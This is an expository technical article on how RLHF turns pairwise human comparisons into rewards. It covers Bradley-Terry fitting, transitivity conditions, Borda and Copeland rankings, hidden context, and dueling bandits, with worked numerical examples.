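# Preference models and reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

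## How comparisons become a reward, and what that assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of what it writes. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This makes it fluent, but it can still ignore an instruction or make things up. So developers show people two of its responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and collect many thousands of these choices. A second model learns to predict the choices by giving each response a number, called the reward. A final round of training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high rewards.

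Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people are far better at recognizing acceptable behavior than at describing it. But reinforcement learning needs a number to increase, which a comparison doesn't provide. The standard way to get one is to borrow an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons, that every response has a fixed value and people's choices follow those values except for some noise. Researchers dispute whether real choices behave like this, and how much it matters to the finished model if they don't.

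### From two responses to a trained policy

InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, shows the steps at a realistic scale. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators, the term for people who compare or rate responses. The annotators first wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Annotators then ranked model responses to some 33,000 prompts, between four and nine responses at a time. The team broke each ranking into pairs, getting six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the language model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses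 more probable. In this role the language model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

Some information is lost before fitting starts. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so an annotator who would pick A over B, B over C and C over A in separate comparisons cannot show this when ranking all three at once. Strength of preference is often lost too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected graded preferences for Anthropic's early assistant, dropped the comparisons with the weakest grade, and treated the rest as wins and losses of equal weight. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from an RLHF course, Lambert says that almost everyone in practice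 reduces the data to "chosen" and "rejected" in this way.

The step from wins and losses to rewards runs through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it sets the probability that an annotator prefers $A$ to

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}},$$

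where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives 0.731. Any increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability in this way is a link function, and the logistic function is one choice among many. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the usual story behind it. The annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks whichever total is larger. If the errors are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the logistic formula comes out exactly. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different link function and the Thurstone model of the 1920s.

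Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winning response and $y_l$ for the losing one, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the reward model scores the preferred response one point above the other, the loss for that comparison is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point below, the loss is 1.31, so training raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 therefore fit the comparisons exactly as well as 2, 1 and 0, and a reward of 5 has no meaning without another reward to compare it with.

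The policy then trains on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. It is zero when the policy $\pi$ assigns the same probabilities as the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and grows as the two diverge. Developers include it because a reward model is only trustworthy on responses similar to those that annotators compared, and training a policy to maximize reward pushes it toward responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Under this objective, the optimal policy's probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. For example, if three responses start out equally likely and have rewards 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities become 0.67,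 0.24 and 0.09 with $\beta = 1$, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 with $\beta = 0.5$.

The policy depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as on how the responses rank. But a Bradley-Terry gap measures how reliably annotators prefer one response to another, which may not match how much better it is. If 99 of 100 annotators prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, the typo lowers the reward by 4.6 points, while a 73% preference based on substance corresponds to a gap of only about 1 point. Bai and colleagues conceded that there was no good reason to use the fitted score directly as the reward, and did so because earlier work had.

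*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that fits the policy directly to the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy to express a response's implicit reward as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in every comparison. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss, so it still assumes that the choices reflect a single score for each response.

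### Reward models and preference models

A reward model takes one response to a prompt and returns a number. A preference model takes two responses to the same prompt and returns the probability that the first is preferred. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) compares the two. Any reward model can be turned into a preference model by adding a link function, which converts the difference between two rewards into a probability. The reverse isn't always possible, because a preference model can return probabilities that no set of rewards would produce. Ten responses form 45 pairs, whose probabilities could in principle take any values, but ten rewards give only nine independent differences from which to compute them. A set of pairwise probabilities that isn't assumed to come from underlying scores is called a general preference.

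The names can mislead readers of the laboratories' own papers. Bai and colleagues' "preference model" gives a single response a single score, which they use as the reward. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they use "reward modeling" and "preference modeling" interchangeably in *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team. Their model also gives each response a single score, and it is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both are reward models in the sense used here.

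### One example, four versions

Suppose three responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B in 73.1% of comparisons, B beats C in 73.1%, and A beats C in 88.1%. The first two rates determine the third because the odds multiply. The odds are 2.72 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, so they are 7.39 to 1 for A over C. If annotators produced the first two rates but a different rate for A against C, no set of rewards would fit all three.

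| Rate at which A beats C | Bradley-Terry fits | Some link function fits | Majorities follow an order | A mixture of fixed rankings fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.881 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.75 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.60 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.40 | no | no | no | no |

If the preference probability is 0.75 at a reward gap of two points, Bradley-Terry is wrong, because it predicts 0.881, but very little else has to be wrong. A link function that rises steeply at first and then flattens out can turn a gap of one point into 0.731 and a gap of two into 0.75 without changing the rewards.

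No increasing link function can fit a rate of 0.60 for A over C. A scores above B and B above C, so the gap from A to C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and an increasing function cannot give a larger gap a lower probability. The 0.60 rate violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only the smaller of the two rates. (*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* uses the same conditions to classify how roundworms choose between odors.) Since both rates are 0.731 here, 0.60 violates the moderate condition too. It satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time. The scores 2, 1 and 0 still pick the majority's favorite in every pair,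 but they don't reproduce all the rates.

If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but the probability that A beats C is only 0.40, the majority preferences form a cycle. No scores can agree with all three, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the transitivity that a link function imposes the "decisive disadvantage" of that approach, though most of the theoretical literature uses it.

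With only three responses, strong stochastic transitivity and a single link function look like nearly the same requirement, but with four, preferences can satisfy the first and violate the second. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with cars. Buyers who see a large difference in fuel economy always take the more economical car, and otherwise they go by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6 of 8 comparisons, and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8, so the gap in score from 1 to 2 must be larger than the gap from 3 to 4. Adding the gap from 2 to 3 to both makes the gap from 1 to 3 larger than the gap from 2 to 4. Yet car 1 beats car 3 in 7 of 8 comparisons and car 2 beats car 4 every time, which requires the opposite. Nobody's preferences are circular, and strong stochastic transitivity holds throughout. The scores fail because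 buyers care about two things and weigh them differently from pair to pair, which seems similar to judging a response on accuracy and tone. The paper also cites older choice experiments in which the standard link functions fit people's choices badly while strong stochastic transitivity usually held. Those experiments did not involve language models, so they are suggestive at best about RLHF data.

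Voting theory offers two ways to identify the top response when scores are in doubt. A Condorcet winner beats each other response in more than half of comparisons. A is the Condorcet winner in the first three versions of the example, and the last version has none. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the other responses. In the last version, the Borda scores are 0.57 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.43 for C, so A comes first despite losing to C. With ample data and unrestricted rewards, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if preferences have no ties and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. A cycle can also occur when there is a Condorcet winner, if the responses in the cycle all lose to it.

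### What random utility models do and do not rule out

Random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if each option has one score and the noise around the scores is independent and identically distributed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) defines them this way just before stating that they all satisfy it, so its statement is true. The same claim is common, but in wider usage a random utility model is any model in which the chooser attaches a random value to each option and takes the highest. Some of these models violate strong stochastic transitivity, so a violation does not refute the whole family.

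Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, stress that transitivity requires the noise to be both independent and identically distributed. Their counterexample is an old set of four dice. The first has four 4s and two 0s, the second has six 3s, the third has two 6s and four 2s, and the fourth has three 5s and three 1s. Each die beats the next two times in three, and the fourth beats the first equally often. The rolls are independent and each die has a well-defined average, but the dice form a cycle because their spreads differ.

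Cycles can also arise when the values of different responses are not independent. Suppose each comparison comes from a chooser with a fixed ranking, but different choosers have different rankings. Values are then random, because they depend on who is choosing, and correlated across responses. This is a random utility model in the wider sense. Its majorities can cycle even though no individual's preferences do, and three groups of choosers are enough for this to happen. Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture of orderings to explain the cycles they find in language models' choices, so their explanation belongs to the family of models that their sentence seems to exclude.

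A mixture of rankings can explain some cycles but not all. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so their rates, averaged over any population of rankings, add up to at most 2. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives the same condition in the form $P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$, and notes that it neither implies weak stochastic transitivity nor follows from it. In the example above, a rate of 0.48 for A against C would make a cycle that a mixture can explain, since the left side is 0.98. At a rate of 0.40, the left side is 1.06, which disagreement between people with fixed rankings cannot produce if the same population judges all three pairs. Something about how people choose must then depend on which pair they are shown.

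### Four assumptions that usually travel together

In the same lecture, Lambert lists the axioms, including transitivity, under which a single utility function can represent someone's preferences, and asserts that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. That may be right, but it doesn't distinguish between several kinds of failure that have different effects and need different fixes.

The most basic assumption is that each response has a score. A rate of 0.40 contradicts this assumption, unless the rate is an accident of a small sample. With a rate of 0.60, the scores may be fine, and the assumption that one link function holds for all pairs may be wrong instead. For example, A might be a long, careful explanation and C a short joke. Annotators find the two hard to compare and guess more often, so they respond to a gap of two points as if it were 0.4 of a point, and A wins 60% of the time.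 Someone who knew this could keep the rewards and let the noise vary by pair. Varying the noise can't explain a rate of 0.40, because guessing never brings the better response's win rate below one half.

RLHF as usually practiced also assumes that the score is the same for every annotator on every occasion. The rate of 0.731 for A over B could come from a population in which each annotator picks A about 73% of the time, or from one in which 73% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. Bradley-Terry doesn't distinguish between the two. Halpern and colleagues describe how this leads people to treat annotators as interchangeable and a conflicting judgment as a noisy reading of a shared truth. Agreement statistics don't settle which population one has. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally contentious,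 that would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16 on each pair. The minority judgments could come from people who misread the question, who wanted something else, or who would have answered differently on a better day.

The remaining assumption is that annotators notice what matters. The table of rates can't test this. Suppose A contains an invented citation that nobody checks. Annotators may still choose A over B and B over C at a rate of 0.731, and A over C at 0.881. Bradley-Terry will then fit perfectly while rewarding the fabrication. Ouyang and colleagues raise a less obvious version of the problem. Their annotators had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted from the text alone. An annotator who guesses wrong in the same way each time still produces consistent data.

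## The case for keeping a reward model

A reward model can be useful even if annotators' choices don't come from a fixed score. The simplest reason is that it takes less computation to rank responses. Ranking 1,000 responses to a prompt takes 1,000 evaluations with a reward model, while comparing every pair with a preference model takes 499,500. A knockout tournament finds a winner in 999 comparisons, but if the preferences contain a cycle, the winner can depend on how the responses are paired. A reward model also simplifies training because it can score a single response, whereas developers using a preference model must first choose another response to compare it with.

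A reward model can also score responses that no annotator has seen, because it computes the score from the text. That score determines the predicted preference between the new response and every other response. A neural preference model can also compare new responses, but its predictions for different pairs aren't guaranteed to be consistent. Wang, Liu and Jin have proved that when preferences do follow from a reward, ordinary reward-based algorithms can learn from comparisons with little overhead.

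Fitting scores also filters noise. Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 73 of 100, but only one annotator has compared A with C, and that annotator chose C. A table of raw win rates would put A's chance against C at zero. A Bradley-Terry fit puts it at 87%, because the other 200 comparisons outweigh the single comparison of A with C. This corrects an error if the annotator misclicked, but if people really do prefer C to A, it overrides the only direct evidence of that preference. Defenders of the reward model assume that errors are much more common than real reversals.

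### What the utility theorem establishes

A more theoretical argument for scores comes from decision theory. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning probability mixes of outcomes. They placed four conditions on its preferences:

- Completeness: for any lotteries $L$ and $M$, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
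- Transitivity: an agent that likes $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $M$ at least as much as $N$, likes $L$ at least as much as $N$.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$, some mix of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$.
- Independence: mixing both $L$ and $M$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

They proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function $u$ represents them, so that

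$$L \succsim M \iff \mathbb{E}_{L}[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_{M}[u].$$

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so for three responses we can set the utility of the best, A, to 1 and the worst, C, to 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and an 80% chance of A with a 20% chance of C, then B's utility is 0.8.

This applies to RLHF because a policy is a lottery over responses and, apart from the KL penalty, training ranks policies by expected reward. There is also a well-known argument that an agent's preferences should at least be transitive. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap around the cycle and end up where it started, but with less money. So a coherent agent choosing among policies has a utility function to maximize, and a reward model looks like a reasonable attempt to estimate it.

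But the theorem assumes the axioms, and whether annotators satisfy them is an empirical question that arguments about why people ought to avoid cycles can't settle. The usual data can't test most of the axioms, because annotators choose between two finished texts and never between lotteries. Even if every annotator satisfied all four axioms, their pooled choices could still form a cycle.

The Bradley-Terry reward also isn't the theorem's utility, since its gaps reflect how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. In the earlier example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, expected reward treats a coin flip between A and C as equal to B. Yet annotators might strongly prefer getting B for certain, perhaps because C contains a dangerous mistake, and still produce the same win rates when they compare finished texts. Accepting the theorem therefore doesn't by itself give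 anyone a reason to maximize the expected value of this score.

### What Bradley-Terry learns when no scores fit

Defenders of reward models therefore argue mostly that a false model can still be a good enough approximation to rank responses well. One can also work out exactly how Bradley-Terry ranks responses when no rewards reproduce the data.

Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, the data are unlimited, and the rewards can take any values. Write $p_{ij}$ for the rate at which response $i$ beats response $j$. The fit minimizes

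$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{i<j}\big[p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j) + p_{ji}\log\sigma(r_j-r_i)\big].$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The left side is the number of wins $i$ can expect if it meets each rival once, and the right side is the number that the fitted rewards predict. So the fit matches each response's total wins, although it may get every individual pair wrong. If $r_i$ is higher than $r_j$, the model predicts that $i$ does better than $j$ against every third response and wins more than half of its comparisons with $j$, so $i$ must have more total wins. Dividing total wins by the number of rivals gives the Borda score, so Bradley-Terry ranks responses by Borda score, whatever the true preferences are.

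Here is a case where that matters:

| Response | Rate against A | Rate against B | Rate against C | Borda score | Majorities won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.33 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A might be a one-line answer, B a full explanation, and C the same explanation with a mistake in it. A small majority of annotators like A best, the rest like it least, and nearly everyone prefers B to C. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, but the fitted model ranks B first. It predicts that A beats B 39% of the time (the true rate is 55%), that A beats C 71% of the time (also 55%), and that B beats C 79% of the time (95%). Each response's predicted win rates still add up to the true total. For A, 0.39 + 0.71 and 0.55 + 0.55 both equal 1.10.

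Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. B is the safer choice, since few people rank it last, while 45% rank A last. The influence of C is harder to defend. If annotators had compared only A and B, the fit would have put A ahead by 0.20. Adding C, which hardly anyone wants, puts B ahead by 0.44. A developer could change which response comes first by adding a worse version of one of them to the comparisons.

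This reversal cannot happen if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under that condition, a response that beats B also does at least as well as B against every third response, so it has the higher Borda score. A Bradley-Terry fit to equally sampled pairs then ranks every pair as the majority does, even if the logistic link function is wrong. In the example, A beats C only 55% of the time, but strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 95%. The preferences contain no cycle and even satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, so a fairly mild departure from the strong condition is enough to change the winner. The older choice experiments in which strong stochastic transitivity usually held support keeping a reward model, if their results carry over to language model responses.

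### What hidden context does to the score

The Borda result comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023). They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what day it is, or which instructions the annotator was following. They write the value of response $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, and assume that the annotator picks whichever response has the higher value given $z$. The learner sees only the choice rates averaged over $z$.

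One of their theorems supports keeping a reward model. If hidden context only adds noise to each response's average value, and the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response, then Bradley-Terry recovers the order of the average values under a mild condition on the noise. The noise can be normal or uniform, so Bradley-Terry can recover this order even when its logistic formula is wrong.

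A Bradley-Terry reward model goes wrong when context matters more for some responses than for others. One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about it and 20% gain ten. The information is worth 1.2 units on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry sets its reward 1.39 points below that of leaving it out. The comparisons and the reward gap would be the same if the low-income students gained a thousand units each.

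Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons. If the low-income students gained only one unit, leaving the information out would be better on average, but the data would be the same. A preference model would face the same limit, so the result supports collecting other kinds of feedback rather than dropping the score. The flattening can also help, because the Borda score averages a response's percentile across contexts, which stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding everything.

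Borda scoring also lets voters gain by lying, a problem familiar from elections. If all of A's supporters in the table above claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall from 0.70 to about 0.44, and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep scores, but their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores, for example a mean and a variance. They tested it on Anthropic's early comparison data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into causing harm. Their method did slightly worse than the ordinary model when they used average scores. When they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead, the rate fell to 20.3%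 for one version and 13.4% for another, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to about 66%. The models only ranked ready-made pairs of responses, which is weaker evidence than a trained policy would provide, but the results suggest that some of the damage from hidden context can be repaired without giving up scores.

### The reply from single labels and majority votes

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation for why RLHF works as well as it does even though reward modeling can rank a Condorcet winner second. Developers usually collect one label per pair, because paying a second annotator would double the cost. Each response therefore either wins or loses against each rival. Its fitted wins still equal its observed wins, which are now the number of rivals it beat. Ranking by this number is called the Copeland rule in voting theory.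 A response that beats every rival has more wins than any other response, so the fit puts it first.

The same reasoning applies when several annotators judge each pair and the developer records only the majority's choice. In the table, A wins two majorities, B wins one and C wins none, so a reward model fitted to majority labels ranks A first. Xiao and colleagues call this version Copeland RLHF and recommend it for developers who can afford several annotators per pair. They describe the success of single labels as "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money.

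Single labels give a weaker guarantee than this suggests, because the theorem concerns the winner *in the recorded labels*, and each label is one draw from the population. In the table, the label for A against B favors B 45% of the time. If a different annotator judges each pair, single labels put B first more often than A: B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%, and A wins both with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. Most of the remaining cases are cycles, for which the fit gives all three responses the same reward. If one annotator instead judges all three pairs from a fixed ranking, as when InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once, A comes first about 55% of the time.

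Even that advantage may not survive in a real reward model. A neural network learns from thousands of prompts, and many of them will offer similar choices, such as a short answer against a full explanation. Over many such prompts, A averages 1.10 wins per prompt and B averages 1.40, the same totals that underlie the Borda scores, however the annotators divide up the pairs. To the extent that the network treats similar choices alike, it will reproduce the ranking that single labels were supposed to avoid.

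Majority votes solve the sampling problem only if each pair gets enough votes. With three annotators per pair, the majority favors A over B 57% of the time, barely better than one annotator. Reaching 95% would take about 270 annotators. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more annotators and much more data.

Noiseless labels can also prevent any finite rewards from minimizing the loss. If A wins both of its comparisons, the fitted model must predict exactly two wins for A. The logistic function never reaches 1, so finite rewards always predict fewer than two, and raising A's reward always lowers the loss a little more. The proof in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* sets the derivative to zero, which assumes a finite optimum, but none exists when the labels have a Condorcet winner.

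Siththaranjan and colleagues preserve the ranking and get a unique finite answer by adding a small penalty on large rewards, $\lambda/2$ times the sum of their squares. But the gaps between rewards then depend on the size of the penalty. With majority labels for the three responses and the loss summed over the three pairs, the gap between A and B is 1.8 points at $\lambda = 0.1$, 3.4 at 0.01 and 5.2 at 0.001. If the responses start out equally likely and the KL penalty has weight 1, the best policy would produce A about 6, 30 or 190 times as often as B, even though annotators prefer A to B by only 55 to 45. In practice, early stopping may limit the gaps instead of an explicit penalty, but the stopping point is no more related to how much people prefer A than $\lambda$ is.

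This conflicts with another of Xiao and colleagues' aims. They argue that picking a winner may be the wrong goal for a language model, because a model can vary its responses. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, the model could produce them in that proportion. They prove that a distribution matching every pairwise rate in this way exists if and only if the Bradley-Terry model holds, and that the fitted rewards then recover it. This is a good argument for reward models, but it applies only when the training labels preserve the actual rates. Majority labels turn 60% into 100%, which preserves the winner but discards the proportions.

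### The closest Bradley-Terry model

The results so far concern a small set of responses and, for the Borda ranking, equal numbers of comparisons. Real datasets are less tidy. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead, with any mix of prompts, winning responses and losing responses. They prove that, apart from a constant and a scale factor, the Bradley-Terry loss equals

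$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{true rate for } y \text{ over } y' \,\|\, \text{fitted rate}\big)\Big],$$

where the average counts each pair as often as annotators compared it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same measure of divergence as in the KL penalty. If some reward function reproduces all the rates, and the model can represent it, unlimited data will recover those rates on the pairs that annotators compared. If not, the fit is the closest Bradley-Terry model by this measure.

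That gives a precise meaning to the claim that a reward model is a good approximation, although the closest model can still be far from the preferences it approximates. The fit in the table is the closest available, yet it reverses a majority preference. Because of the weighting, the fitted rewards also depend on how the developer collects the data. If annotators compare A with B exactly four times as often as each of the other pairs, A and B get equal rewards. If they compare A with B more often than that, A ranks first. Two developers could therefore sample the same population, with the same preferences, and train their policies toward different responses.

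Pukdee and colleagues also give a way to make the Bradley-Terry model true by design. Suppose that, for each prompt, a developer draws the winning response from one source and the losing response independently from another. Bradley-Terry then holds exactly, with reward

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_{+}(y \mid x)}{p_{-}(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources produce the response. A developer could do this by using a strong language model for the winners and a weak one for the losers. A response that the strong model produces four times as often gets a reward of 1.39. But this reward measures how typical a response is of the strong model, so it also favors any verbal habits that the weak model lacks. A perfect fit of this kind shows nothing about whether the reward tracks quality.

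With limited data, the margin and connectivity also matter. The margin is the size of the true reward gaps, and a small error can reverse the ranking of two responses only if their rewards are close. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link all the responses together. If annotators compare short answers only with short answers and essays only with essays, the data determine the rewards within each group but not the gap between the groups. In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that poor connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but good connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Making losing responses either very easy or very hard to tell from winning ones reduced connectivity. The paper's error bounds allow for a network that can't represent the true reward, but they all assume that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they don't cover annotators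 whose choices don't reflect a true reward.

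## Dueling models: learning from comparisons without a score

A developer can learn from the win rates themselves instead of fitting the closest reward. Researchers often call this approach "dueling", but they use the word in two easily confused senses.

"Dueling" can describe feedback in which an annotator sees two responses and picks one, rather than rating a single response. Such feedback is compatible with a hidden reward. For example, Bai and colleagues fitted a reward model to Anthropic's early comparison data, which was dueling feedback. "Dueling" can also describe a model of preferences whose basic object is a general preference, with no reward behind it. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explains that researchers coined the term for one problem with specific assumptions and later applied it to many variants,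 some of which dropped those assumptions.

### Dueling bandits

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees a noisy reward. It has to balance trying unfamiliar options against using the one that has done best so far. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost by not using the best option from the start.

*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) adapted this to search engines, where nobody observes a payoff because a click doesn't reveal how good a page of results was in absolute terms. But an engine can merge the results of two ranking methods into one page and record which method's results get more clicks, which gives a fairly reliable comparison. Yue and Joachims assumed that each method had a hidden utility and that a link function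 turned differences in utility into win rates, so in the first dueling bandit model only the feedback was comparative.

Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied the version with a fixed list of $K$ options. In each round $t$ the learner picks two options, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and sees only which one wins. If $a^*$ is the best option, the regret after $T$ rounds is

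$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(P(a^* \succ a_t) - \tfrac12\big) + \big(P(a^* \succ b_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

If the best option would beat the two chosen ones 60% and 70% of the time, the regret for that round is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Both options count because the user sees results from both. Regret is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself, which teaches it nothing. A more lenient measure, weak regret, counts only the better of the two chosen options, which gives 0.1 here.

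Their algorithm keeps one option as the current champion and compares it with all the others in rotation. It drops an option once the champion has clearly beaten it, and any option that clearly beats the champion takes its place. When one option remains, the learner uses it for the rest of the rounds. The best version has expected regret of order

$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\log T,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the best option's win rate against the runner-up minus one half. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ has a simple explanation. Halving the margin between two options means that the learner needs about four times as many comparisons to tell them apart, but each mistaken choice costs half as much, so regret only doubles.

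The guarantee needs three assumptions. The options must have a true order, the win rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and margins must not grow faster than they add up. If $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$, the last condition requires

$$P(A \succ C) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \big(P(A \succ B) - \tfrac12\big) + \big(P(B \succ C) - \tfrac12\big).$$

Bradley-Terry satisfies all three assumptions. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 0.231 for each neighboring pair and 0.381 for A over C, which lies between 0.231 and the sum of the two neighboring margins, 0.462. The assumptions don't require a score, as the car buyers example showed for strong stochastic transitivity, but they rule out cycles. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) relaxed strong stochastic transitivity, so that A could beat C by a smaller margin than A beats B.

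A general preference model drops all three assumptions, but the version in the survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues still assumes that every pair has a fixed win probability and that each comparison is an independent draw from it. An annotator who judges differently when tired, or who remembers the previous pair, breaks these assumptions even though the model has no score.

The regret formula is also a problem because it refers to a best option $a^*$. When options have scores, $a^*$ is the one with the highest score, but without scores there may be no best option.

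### What "best" means without a score

The simplest definition of the best option is the Condorcet winner, the option that would win a majority of comparisons against each of the others. Much of the early work on dueling bandits assumed that one exists. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, tested this assumption on random subsets of 136 ways of ranking search results, using simulated clicks from users looking for general information on a broad topic. The chance of finding a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. Simulated clicks are poor evidence about how people judge language model responses, but the result shows that the assumption can fail in cases that weren't constructed to break it.

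Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Each response beats one of the others and loses to one, so there is no Condorcet winner, and counting majority wins gives a three-way tie.

| Response | Rate against A | Rate against B | Rate against C | Borda score | Share in von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
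| B | 0.20 | – | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1/6 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | – | 0.45 | 1/2 |

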